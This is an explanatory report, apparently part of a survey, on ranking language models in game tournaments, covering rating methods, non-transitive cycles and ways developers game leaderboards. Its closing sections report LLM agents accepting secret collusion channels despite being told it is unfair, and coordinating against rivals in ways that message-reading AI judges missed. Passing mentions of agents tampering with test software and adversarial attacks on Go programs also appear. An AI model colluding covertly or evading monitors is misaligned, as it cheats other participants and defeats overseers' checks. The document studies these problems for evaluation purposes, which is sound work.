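The adaptive schedule recovered the order better than the uniform schedule did, but not the sizes of the gaps. It put the tournament's runner-up first in 77.5 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent for the uniform schedule. The top two were only 6.7 points apart in the full tournament, with an interval from −62 to +67, so it is unclear which was better. Still, the adaptive schedule favoured one of them so consistently that it may be introducing a bias.

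This is good evidence that the scheduler reduces the number of episodes needed in chess. Plomecka and colleagues have not run the same check on the other nine games, because playing the skipped episodes would cost another $2.37 million.

### One ranking from ten games

To combine the games, Plomecka and colleagues weight each episode by one divided by the number of episodes of that game. Every game then contributes equally, although Bargaining has more than three times as many episodes as chess. *GameBench* (2024) weights matches the same way.

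Each episode counts only as a win, a draw or a loss, which can matter in poker. In the earlier tournament, Grok 4 won the third-most chips per hand but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 416.2–431.6 | 9 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 354.3–368.1 | 9 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356.1 | 348.6–363.5 | 9 |
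| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313.3 | 306.1–320.8 | 10 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 283.6 | 276.5–290.1 | 10 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 271.6–285.2 | 9 |
| 39 | GPT-6 Luna | 77.8 | 69.4–86.0 | 9 |

Carbon's lead of 63 points over Argon corresponds to a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−63/400)) ≈ 59 percent.

Argon leads Claude Fable 5.2 by only 5 rating points, which implies an expected score of 50.7 percent when the two play each other. Confirming a lead that small would take about 38,000 direct games.

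The 59 percent figure averages over very large differences between games. Carbon ranks first in six games and second in two, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes. The ratings for individual games imply that it would beat Argon 83 percent of the time in chess but only 3 percent of the time in Dots and Boxes. Carbon also wrote more than twice as much text per turn in Dots and Boxes as any other model, so it may have had trouble with the harness there as well as with the game. The top three models have no poker results because the poker data stop in early October.

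Weighting the ten games equally gives half of the weight to similar skills, because five of them are board games in which both players see everything. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results, which reversed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models and moved some models by as many as five places. The same four models stayed on top under five of these methods. The sixth, which gave equal weight to categories of games, put GPT-5.5 fourth and GPT-6 Astra fifth.

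A simpler alternative is to count how many opponents each model beats. *Alpha-Kitten* includes both this match record and a Bradley–Terry rating. A 52–48 win counts as much as a 70–30 win in the match record, but the larger win gives a higher Bradley–Terry rating. The two methods can rank models differently, so the organiser should choose between them before seeing the results.

### Adding models without moving the scale

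Elo ratings have no natural zero. In the first version of this ranking, which had 23 models, Plomecka and colleagues set the weakest one to 0. For the 39-model version, they fixed the average of 15 unchanged models at its original value of 165.49 and placed the new models relative to that. Setting the weakest of the 39 to 0 would have lowered every rating by about 78 points, even though no model had got worse.

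A new model starts with the full target against every model still in the schedule, and the scheduler reduces the targets as the model's level becomes clear. Adding 16 models took 81,636 episodes and cost about $639,000, or roughly $40,000 per model. The scheduler also ran 2,081 extra episodes between the 15 unchanged models. Only two of their 105 pairs changed order.

Six older models left the schedule in early October, though their results still count. Because they left, 293 combinations of a game and a pair of models were never played. Carbon, for instance, has never played o3, so their comparison relies entirely on shared opponents. Plomecka and colleagues excluded these combinations when calculating the savings, which would otherwise have risen to 63.1 percent.

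### What the intervals cover

The intervals come from a bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by reusing the data. For each game, pair of models and seat order, a program randomly draws as many episodes as were played, allowing repeats. It then refits all the ratings and repeats the process 500 times. A model's interval covers the middle 95 percent of its resulting ratings and is about 14 points wide on average. In one such analysis, 691 of the 741 pairs of models were clearly separated, but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were.

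These intervals show how much the ratings might change if the same models played the same games again, with the same harness and schedule. They don't include uncertainty about the choice of games, because every repetition uses the same ten games. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which covers ten modern board games, has intervals with the same limitation.

The size of Carbon's lead over Argon depends heavily on which games are in the suite. The lead averages about 63 points over the nine games that both have played, but it would average about 147 without Dots and Boxes. If the nine games were a random sample of all the games an organiser might have chosen, the standard error of the 63-point average would be about 90 points. Carbon is still probably the better player of games like these, because it is ahead in eight of the nine.

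The intervals also leave out the effect of prompts and other parts of the harness. Plomecka and colleagues reran eight models on an updated harness, using 34,725 episodes. All eight ratings rose, by between 20.6 and 101.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, which implies that it would win 64 percent of games against the same model on the old harness. Changes in the pool may explain part of these gains, but no model with an unchanged harness gained more than 19.2 points.

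The schedule can shift a rating by a similar amount. In one simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model and let the scheduler add it again. The top three ended up 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings, even though the simulated results were generated from the models' fitted strengths. The simulated scheduler usually stopped lopsided matchups after two episodes, while the real one had played about seven. With fewer easy wins in the data, the best models' ratings moved closer to the middle.

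Finally, a model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool. GPT-5.5's rating fell by 27 points, about twice the width of its interval, as the pool grew from 23 models to 39, even though its harness stayed the same.

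## When a ranking depends on who else is playing

Suppose model A beats model B in 70 percent of their games, B beats C in 70 percent, and C beats A in 70 percent. This is a non-transitive pattern, like rock-paper-scissors. Each model wins half of its games overall, so the three tie.

Now suppose the organiser adds a copy of B to the pool, perhaps the same model under another name. A gains an opponent it usually beats, and C gains one it usually loses to. The average win rates become 57 percent for A, 50 percent for B and its copy, and 43 percent for C, although no model has changed. With ten identical Bs, A's average would be 66 percent.

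Bradley–Terry ratings have the same problem. With one copy of B in the pool, A's rating is 35 Elo points above B's and 70 above C's. The 70-point gap implies A should beat C in 60 percent of games, but it wins 30 percent. No choice of ratings could fix this, because one number per model can't represent a cycle.

Rankings often include near copies of a model, though rarely exact ones. The 39 models in Game Arena come from only four companies, and several are versions of one another. If two versions share a weakness, every rival that can exploit it benefits twice. In Agent Island, an extra version could also help other models from the same company, since jurors tend to support finalists from their own company.

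### Nash averaging

In Nash averaging, a rating that copies can't change, each model's score is its average result against a weighted mix of opponents. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, find the weights as follows:

1. Convert each win rate *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A rate of 70 percent becomes +0.85, 30 percent becomes −0.85, and 50 percent becomes 0.
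2. Imagine two people who each pick a model, at random if they like. Each person's payoff is the log-odds of their model against the other person's.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium, a set of probabilities from which neither person could gain by changing their own. If there are several, choose the one that spreads the probability most evenly.
4. Rate each model by its average log-odds against that equilibrium mix.

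In the original cycle, the equilibrium gives each model a probability of one third, and all three ratings are 0. With the copy of B in the pool, picking each of the four models a quarter of the time is not an equilibrium, because someone who always picked A would average (0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85) / 4 = +0.21 against it. The equilibrium is one third for A, one third for C, and one sixth for each B. A's rating is then

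0.85/6 + 0.85/6 − 0.85/3 = 0,

and the other ratings are also 0. However many copies of B join the pool, they share the one third that B had alone.

If one model beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that model. The rest are then rated only by their results against the winner, which can make the ranking unstable. Suppose that A beats B in 82 percent of games, B beats C in 82 percent, and A and C are almost even. If C has the slightest edge over A, the three form a cycle and all their ratings are 0. If A has the slightest edge over C, B drops to last place with a rating of −1.5, while C stays near 0 despite losing to B 82 percent of the time. Since it takes about 19,600 games to tell a 51 percent win rate from an even one, the published ranking would usually depend on luck.

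Nash averaging can also rank models on tasks, with one person picking the model and the other picking the task that is hardest for it. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 players and 54 Atari games, and a human tied for first with the best programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium may judge agents on just a few tasks and ignore most of the data. An organiser also can't give an important task extra weight. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that the method takes control away from the user, and that its weights are only as good as the agents and tasks in the data.

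### α-Rank

Nash equilibria are hard to compute outside two-player zero-sum games, and a game can have many of them with no obvious way to choose. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) avoids them by considering a hypothetical population whose members all use the same model. Occasionally, one member switches to another model at random. If the new model does better, other members tend to copy it until everyone uses it; otherwise, it usually dies out. α-Rank orders the models by how much time the population spends using each.

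In a population of *m* members, a newcomer with a payoff advantage of *d* takes over with probability

(1 − e^(−α*d*)) / (1 − e^(−*m*α*d*)).

The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect whether a newcomer takes over. When α is large, a newcomer with a higher payoff almost always takes over, and one with a lower payoff almost never does.

Copies change this ranking as well. In the three-model cycle, the population spends a third of its time on each model. With the copy of B and a large α, it spends 40 percent on A and 20 percent on each of the others. C now loses to two possible newcomers instead of one, so the population leaves it twice as quickly.

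A large α also makes α-Rank sensitive to luck, since a 51 percent win rate has nearly the same effect as a 99 percent one. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives an example in which uncertainty about the payoffs makes the ranking uncertain. Still, α-Rank shows which models replace which, so it can reveal cycles that a list of ratings would not show.

### Deviation ratings

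*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends Nash averaging's protection against copies to general-sum games with any number of players. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, someone draws a model for each player using probabilities that everyone knows. Before the draw, each player can accept whatever model comes up or insist on a particular one, and no player can gain by insisting.

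A model's deviation rating is the average change in payoff for a player who leaves the equilibrium to always choose that model, so it is never above zero. When there are many equilibria, the method looks for one that makes the highest rating as low as possible. It then fixes the ratings that have reached this limit and repeats the process for the rest. The resulting ratings are always unique, and standard software can compute them efficiently. Adding a copy of a model gives no player a new option, so all the ratings stay the same.

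Marris and colleagues tried this on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, by treating it as a game between two models and a task. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, each particularly good at something different, such as writing code or summarising. The tie reasonably describes four specialists, but it doesn't help someone choose one model for general use. In two-player zero-sum games, the method gives the same ratings as Nash averaging apart from a constant, so it has the same sudden jumps.

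Nash averaging, α-Rank and deviation ratings all start from a table of results for every possible line-up. Such a table is practical for pairs, but there are about 86 million ways to choose seven different models from Agent Island's 49, and Murphy ran 999 games.

### Treating results as votes

An organiser can also treat each result as a ballot that ranks the models from best to worst. A model that beats each of the others on a majority of ballots is called a Condorcet winner. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) shows that Elo doesn't always rank such a model first. In the paper's example, two ballots rank the models A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by three ballots to two. But A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six, so A has the higher Elo rating.

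C beats each rival on a majority of the ballots, but A wins more comparisons in total, so which of them deserves first place depends on the claim being made.

The Kemeny–Young voting method chooses the order that disagrees with the fewest comparisons on the ballots. Checking every order is impractical, because even 16 models have about 21 trillion. Soft Condorcet Optimization approximates the method by giving each model a rating θ. Whenever a ballot ranks *a* above *b*, it adds a penalty of

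1 / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if the ratings agree with the ballot and close to 1 if they disagree. A computer then adjusts the ratings to make the total as small as it can. The penalty for an upset can't exceed 1, whereas in a Bradley–Terry fit it keeps growing as the upset becomes more surprising.

Lanctot and colleagues tested Soft Condorcet Optimization on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, with nearly 53,000 human players. A finishing order of seven contains 21 pairs, so a random ranking would get 10.5 of them wrong on average. On held-out test games, Elo got 8.34 wrong and Soft Condorcet Optimization got 8.10 wrong. The improvement is small, and the 8.10 figure slightly overstates it, because it was the lowest test error during the run and the error rose again afterwards. In a later comparison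 that Plomecka and colleagues cite, the method also did better than Elo on real Atari data.

The method is not guaranteed to find the best ratings, though it usually put the Condorcet winner first when there was one. It also discards margins, so a narrow win on a ballot counts as much as an easy one. Copies can still change the order. In the 70 percent cycle, three Kemeny–Young orders tie for best, but after the organiser adds a copy of B, the best order puts A first and C last.

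The table applies each method to that cycle.

| Method | Three models | With a copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 50% each | A 57%, each B 50%, C 43% |
| Elo, relative to B | All 0 | A +35, each B 0, C −35 |
| α-Rank with a large α | 33% each | A 40%, each B 20%, C 20% |
| Kemeny–Young | Three orders tie | A, then both Bs, then C |
| Nash averaging and deviation ratings | All 0 | All 0 |

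An organiser can combine ranking methods. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 16 candidates within each game using α-Rank, then merges the rankings with Soft Condorcet Optimization, treating each game as one voter. Five similar board games would therefore still have five votes.

### Repeated prompts and a falling rank

Copied test questions can distort a ranking in the same way that copied models can. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where anyone can submit the same prompt repeatedly.

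One method treats evaluation as a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and two others, called the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. A judge compares the two answers on a scale from −1 to +1. The king's payoff is the score for its model, and the rebel's is the negative of that score. But the rebel gets −1 if it picks the same model as the king, so it has to look for a real rival. The prompt player earns more the further apart the judge rates the answers, so it favours prompts that separate the models. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium.

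The experiment used 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came first in the equilibrium ranking. Liu and colleagues then added repeated copies of prompts on which it did badly. Its Elo rank fell substantially with 250 copies, but it kept first place in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. This stability depended on how they chose among equilibria. A more standard choice, which spreads probability evenly over all prompts including copies, did not keep the ranking stable.

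The experiment is convincing about copies but not about which model was best, because Gemini judged its own answers, a problem Liu and colleagues warn about. Another drawback is that comparing every pair of models eight times on every prompt takes more than half a million judgements.

They also simulated developers who kept releasing whichever new model would get the highest rating. Successive models specialised in the skill the prompts tested most often when rated with Elo, but improved across several skills when given equilibrium ratings. Real developers have other goals, but the simulation shows how an unbalanced set of games could influence what they work on.

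### Where cycles are likely

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue that cycles are most common among middling players. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents the amount of non-transitivity. Very weak players lose to nearly everyone, and very strong players have few weaknesses that a particular style could exploit. In between, many styles are about equally good on average, but each does well against some and badly against others.

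"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that long games contain enormous cycles. If each player can send *n* bits of information through its early moves while both a win and a loss are still possible, then 2ⁿ strategies can use those moves to identify one another and then produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. For Go, *n* is at least 1,000. But these strategies have to lose on purpose against certain opponents, so the proof doesn't show that cycles are common in real contests.

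For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 game-playing programs of different strengths, some of which tried to lose. They found the Nash equilibrium, set aside the programs in it as one group, and repeated this with the rest. A larger group means more non-transitivity at that level of strength. In games that people play for fun, such as Connect Four, the groups were largest at middle levels of strength. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

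Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, was an exception. Its groups kept growing with skill, because strong players have to mix more and more ways of dividing their troops. The shape of the top may also depend on which programs the researchers created, and they acknowledge that their selection was not uniform. If the pattern holds for language models, cycles should be most common in games that the models play only moderately well.

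Language models' results also depend on the pool of opponents, though this is not quite the same as a cycle. Mammadli and colleagues had ten models play Chicken, in which two players choose whether to dare or back down. Daring scores highest against someone who backs down but is disastrous if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96 percent of rounds and had the lowest average score, 69.6 out of 100. The 3B and 30B versions never dared and had the two highest scores, 87.5 and 87.3. In a pool where everyone else backed down, the 8B version would have come first with the same behaviour.

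### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

A program's results against one opponent can differ greatly from what its rating predicts. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program specifically to beat it. This adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateur players could beat the adversary. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo didn't detect the threat until too late. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

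KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: this training, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

An average can hide such a weakness. A program that wins 95 percent of its games against each of 38 opponents and 3 percent against a 39th still averages 93 percent. Nash averaging can exaggerate it. In a pool with only KataGo, the adversary and an amateur, it would rate all three equally because they form a cycle. Users need the average to learn who plays Go best, and the worst matchup if they expect hostile opponents.

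### Checking whether one rating is enough

Despite these problems, a single rating is often a good approximation. Before Liu and colleagues added the repeated prompts, their equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places. Game Arena's ranking also changed little under most other ways of combining its games. Elo ratings are easy to compute, work with missing matchups, and predict win rates directly, so an organiser can reasonably start with them and check how well they predict results.

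Balduzzi and colleagues made this comparison for eight Go programs. Three of them formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that used its value network, another that used its policy network, and an older program called Zen. The last column of the table shows an extended Elo that gives each program two extra numbers to represent cycles.

| Matchup | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
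| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups. The extended version got all three right, but its closer fit is unsurprising because it used three numbers per program to explain only 28 matchups. Copies can distort the extended version too.

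A fairer check is to leave out one pair's games, fit the ratings to the rest, and predict that pair's result. In the 70 percent cycle with a copy of B, a fit to all the games predicts that A beats C 60 percent of the time. Without the games between A and C, the prediction rises to 84 percent, which makes the conflict with the actual 30 percent much clearer.

Organisers can also check for cycles among three models at a time. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the log-odds of A against B, B against C, and C against A add up to zero. In the 70 percent cycle they add up to 2.54. With 40 games per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.6, so the cycle would be obvious. A cycle of 55 percent win rates would add up to only 0.6, and organisers could not distinguish it from chance with 40 games per pair.

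Chance also produces many apparent cycles. If three models are equally good and draws are impossible, their head-to-head records will form a cycle a quarter of the time. A pool of 39 models contains 9,139 groups of three, so some will look strongly cyclic by chance. The organiser can simulate the same schedule many times from the fitted ratings and count the cycles in each simulation. A real count well above the simulated counts would be good evidence of non-transitivity.

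This check can miss a blind spot if the schedule stops lopsided matchups early, as Game Arena's does. A strong model may have played few or no games against a low-rated one that could reliably beat it. Reserving some games for pairs with a confidently predicted winner would make such upsets easier to find.

If the predictions fail, the organiser should publish the full table of pairwise results alongside the rating. To limit the effect of near copies, the organiser can divide one opponent's weight among all versions of a model. Giving B and its copy half a weight each brings A and C back to 50 percent. The organiser should decide which models count as versions of one another before seeing the results.

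## How developers and agents can game an interactive test

A rating method takes game results as given, so it counts a win as skill even if a developer trained the model for that one game, two entrants fixed the result, or an agent tampered with the software. An organiser therefore has to check how models win as well as how often.

### Training on the game itself

Besides playing practice games with a public engine, a developer can train a model on published logs of other models' play. Murphy's logs from Agent Island include the private conversations, the pitches, the written reasons for votes and, where companies expose it, the models' reasoning. They also identify the model behind each anonymous name. A developer could train a model on winning pitches, or on what tends to persuade jurors that are a particular company's models.

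The clearest measurement of how much this kind of training can help comes from a study of the voting site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of a small model the same amount of extra training but varied the share of examples that came from the site. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

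| Training examples from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the improvement is specific to the Arena. The results don't quite show this, because a model can get better at answering people's questions in general without learning more facts. Prompts from a different chat service would have made a better comparison. LMArena, the company that runs the site, also objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to live voting.

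The live site's prompts are partly predictable, though. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts they received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. Some companies also receive far more of these prompts than others. Google's and OpenAI's models each appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while the start-up Reka's appeared in at most 3.3 percent. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models on it, to help them improve those models.

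A developer can also tune a harness to a game, for example by adding advice about openings to the prompt. This takes less work than training the model. The winning team in the Melting Pot Contest did something similar with hand-written rules for each substrate. An organiser can prevent this by running every model in the same harness, but developers may have trained some models in a similar one.

### Changing the rules to see what carries over

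Training on a game counts as gaming the test only if the improvement doesn't carry over to other tasks, and results in the game can't show whether it does. A model that plays a million hands of poker might learn to work out what other players know, which would also help it negotiate, or it might learn only the odds for each starting hand. *Beyond Successful Play (2026)* makes a similar point about repeated hide-and-seek, where a model can score well by noticing how often its opponent picks each hiding place, without inferring anything about what the opponent believes.

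An organiser can investigate by changing the game and measuring how much of a model's lead survives:

1. Have the model play the original game against a comparison model, ideally its own version from before the training.
2. Change the rules, the opponents or the scenario, one at a time, and repeat the games.
3. Convert both win rates to Elo leads and compare them.

Suppose the model wins 65 percent of 400 games under the original rules and 55 percent of 400 after a rule change. Its lead has fallen from 108 Elo points to 35, about a third of its original size. The standard error of that 73-point drop is about 25 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

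The new rules might have made luck more important, which would shrink every model's lead. The organiser should therefore run the same comparison with a pair of models that can't have trained on the game, such as two that are older than it. If the stronger of those two keeps its lead and the suspected model doesn't, the suspected model has probably fitted the original game.

| What changes | Example | What a vanished lead suggests |
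|---|---|---|
| Rules | Chess in which one piece moves differently | The model relied on known openings and patterns |
| Opponents | Models from other companies, or a program | The model had learned particular players' habits |
| Scenario | Bargaining over a lease instead of a pile of items | The model had learned typical prices or wording |

A useful variant of a test should make memorised play fail while still rewarding the claimed ability. Renaming the cards in a card game is too small a change, since a memorised strategy would still work. Switching to MMLU was too large a change to be informative about chat, because MMLU tests a different ability.

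Part of a lead can also come from studying particular opponents. *RevengeBench (2026)* describes an experiment that could measure this. A model writes a program to beat an opponent, with either no information about the opponent, a reconstruction of its code based on how it plays, or its actual code. The difference in results between having no information and having the actual code would show how much a developer could gain by studying rivals' published programs.

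Developers can respond to a changed-rules test by training on many variants. That would weaken the test, but a model that can handle dozens of unfamiliar variants has probably learned something more general than how to play one game.

### Many private entries and one published score

In March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues found them by collecting random comparisons from the site. Google had 10 between January and March. Companies could see each variant's score and then release only one variant. The other scores stayed unpublished.

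To find out how much luck this allows, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena correctly replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. But a developer that can discard low scores benefits from that noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 10 points. By the best-of-many calculation used for hidden tests, the highest of 27 identical entries would then score about 20 points too high on average.

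The larger effects in the paper come from a simulation, and its figures conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

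LMArena is right that fresh votes remove luck, but they don't remove the effect of choosing the variant that best suits the site's voters, because that variant really does win more votes there. LMArena sees this choice as helping companies find their best models. But the Llama 4 Maverick that did well on the site was a version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and the public release was different. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison criticised LMArena's first reply to the paper for not addressing the main problem, that companies could quietly withdraw low scores.

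The rules have since become somewhat stricter. Arena now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. If a company wants a score for a model that is available early on the site, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. A company can still test several variants, and Arena reports those results only to that company.

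In a tournament between models, this kind of selection would cause the released model's rating to fall once it has played new games. The organiser can require developers to register every entry, and can publish all the results and calculate the final ranking only from games played after release. A developer could still run a public game on its own computers and enter the variant that does best.

The paper also found that retiring models can distort the rankings. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing on the site, although the official list of retired models had only 47. Visitors' prompts had changed over time, so the retired models' results came from what was effectively a different test. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. Game Arena also retires models, but this should distort its ratings less because the rules of chess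 stay the same.

### How a team fed points to one player

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a tournament, each pair plays many rounds and the player with the highest total wins.

A 2004 tournament had two unusual rules. The software sometimes carried out the wrong move, and researchers could enter more than one player. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe how the University of Southampton used them:

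1. Each Southampton player began every match with a fixed sequence of moves, which served as a code word.
2. A helper that recognised its team's leader cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points a round.
3. Helpers that recognised each other both cooperated.
4. Against anyone else, a helper always defected, which kept rivals' scores down.

Southampton entered four teams of 28 players. One of its leaders won with 13 percent more points than the best rival, even though it played simple tit-for-tat against outsiders, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. In the researchers' simulations, tit-for-tat without helpers finished in the middle of the table. The entry was within the rules, and University of Southampton's *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* openly describes it as a way for agents to collude. Slany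 and Kienreich's *Mr. Nice Guy and the Cosa Nostra* describes another team of cooperating strategies, which they entered in the same competitions.

The organisers limited each institution to 20 players in 2005, but Southampton won the noisy tournament again, this time by 5 percent. It had improved its signal with an error-correcting code, a sequence of 15 moves that team-mates could recognise even if up to three moves were wrong. If each move has a one in ten chance of going wrong, team-mates recognise 94 percent of these signals, compared with 21 percent if all 15 moves had to match.

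A limit of 20 was far too high. In simulations against 18 other strategies, with one move in ten going wrong, a team of two won 48 percent of tournaments, a team of three won 86 percent and a team of five won 96 percent. Removing the lowest overall scorer after each round made the problem worse. Teams of three or more then won every time, because the helpers earned so much from one another that they were rarely at the bottom.

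An organiser can look for this by recalculating the ranking without any of the suspected helpers' games. Removing only the games within the team isn't enough, because the helpers also lower rivals' scores. Without the helpers, Southampton's leader would have been an ordinary tit-for-tat player.

A company could also inflate its best model's Bradley–Terry rating by entering a second model that plays well against rivals but loses to the best model on purpose. Limiting each company to one entry would prevent this, but would exclude the cheaper and older models that many readers want to compare.

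### Whether models recognise their relatives

Southampton's players were anonymous, so they needed a code to recognise each other. Models in Agent Island also play under anonymous names, yet jurors still favour finalists from their own company. If jurors do this by recognising models from the same company, that company could gain an advantage without arranging for its models to cooperate.

Most of the evidence is against agents deliberately recognizing others from their own model family. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models elect a leader or agree on whom to remove. In every experiment where labels showed each agent's model family, the agents split into groups by label. They did this even when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the groups didn't depend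 on the actual models. None of the 12 experiments without labels produced such groups. However, these agents all shared a goal, and models might look harder for allies in a contest with one winner.

Hiding group labels only works if the players' names don't reveal the same information. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group (2026)* reports that agents kept favouring their own group after the labels disappeared, because they remembered the names of its members. When the same players appeared under new random names, the favouritism fell to about zero for 14 of 15 models.

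Even when models know which participants belong to their own family, the effect may be modest. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven other participants all supported. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time when the participants had no labels, and 16.4 percent when they were labeled as members of the model's own family, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was only 6.9 percent when the participants were labeled as GPT models. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

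Results on whether models can recognise their own writing are mixed. *Know Thyself (2025)* tested ten models and concluded that they lack the ability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* summarises earlier experiments. One found that models had some ability and that extra training made them very good at it. Another found no consistent sign of the ability.

A shared taste in writing therefore seems more likely than recognition to explain the votes in Agent Island. But a developer could train its models to recognise one another, or to slip an agreed phrase into their messages, like Southampton's code word. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes Prisoner's Dilemma strategies that evolved ways of recognising themselves in simulation, without anyone designing the signal.

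The organiser can allow only one model per company and give players new random names in every game. If related models have to play in the same game, another model could rewrite all the messages in a neutral style, but this would also remove some of the persuasive skill that the game is supposed to test.

Another reason to randomize names and speaking order is that an entrant that could choose its name or its turn would have an advantage. In 14,000 games of Mini-Mafia, a small hidden-role game described in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose (2025)*, players called Bob won 56.0 percent of the time and players called Diana 53.8 percent. The hidden "mafioso" won 41.5 percent of games when it spoke last, compared with 35.4 percent overall.

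### Secret alliances between unrelated models

Agents from different companies can also collude if they get the chance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered 12 models either a secret channel to another player or secret strategic hints to share with another player. They told the models that this was unfair to the others. Ten models accepted both offers at least 98 percent of the time.

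Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints about half the time, and Qwen accepted each more often than not. A refusal in one test therefore says little about what a model would do with a differently worded offer. (Claude's refusals also blocked other models' plans, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually picked it as their partner.)

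The researchers then had four small open models play using the tools. The partners coordinated against the other players and opened lasting gaps in the scores. The larger models didn't play these games, so their acceptance shows they were willing but not how much they would gain.

*Colosseum (2026)* compares two ways of catching collusion, reading agents' messages and looking at what they do. When models had a secret channel but no instruction to collude, 58 percent gained some advantage through their actions, while an AI judge reading the messages flagged only 11 percent. *Colosseum* interprets the difference as hidden collusion. But it counted any advantage above zero, and chance alone would put about half the models above zero, so there may have been little collusion to find.

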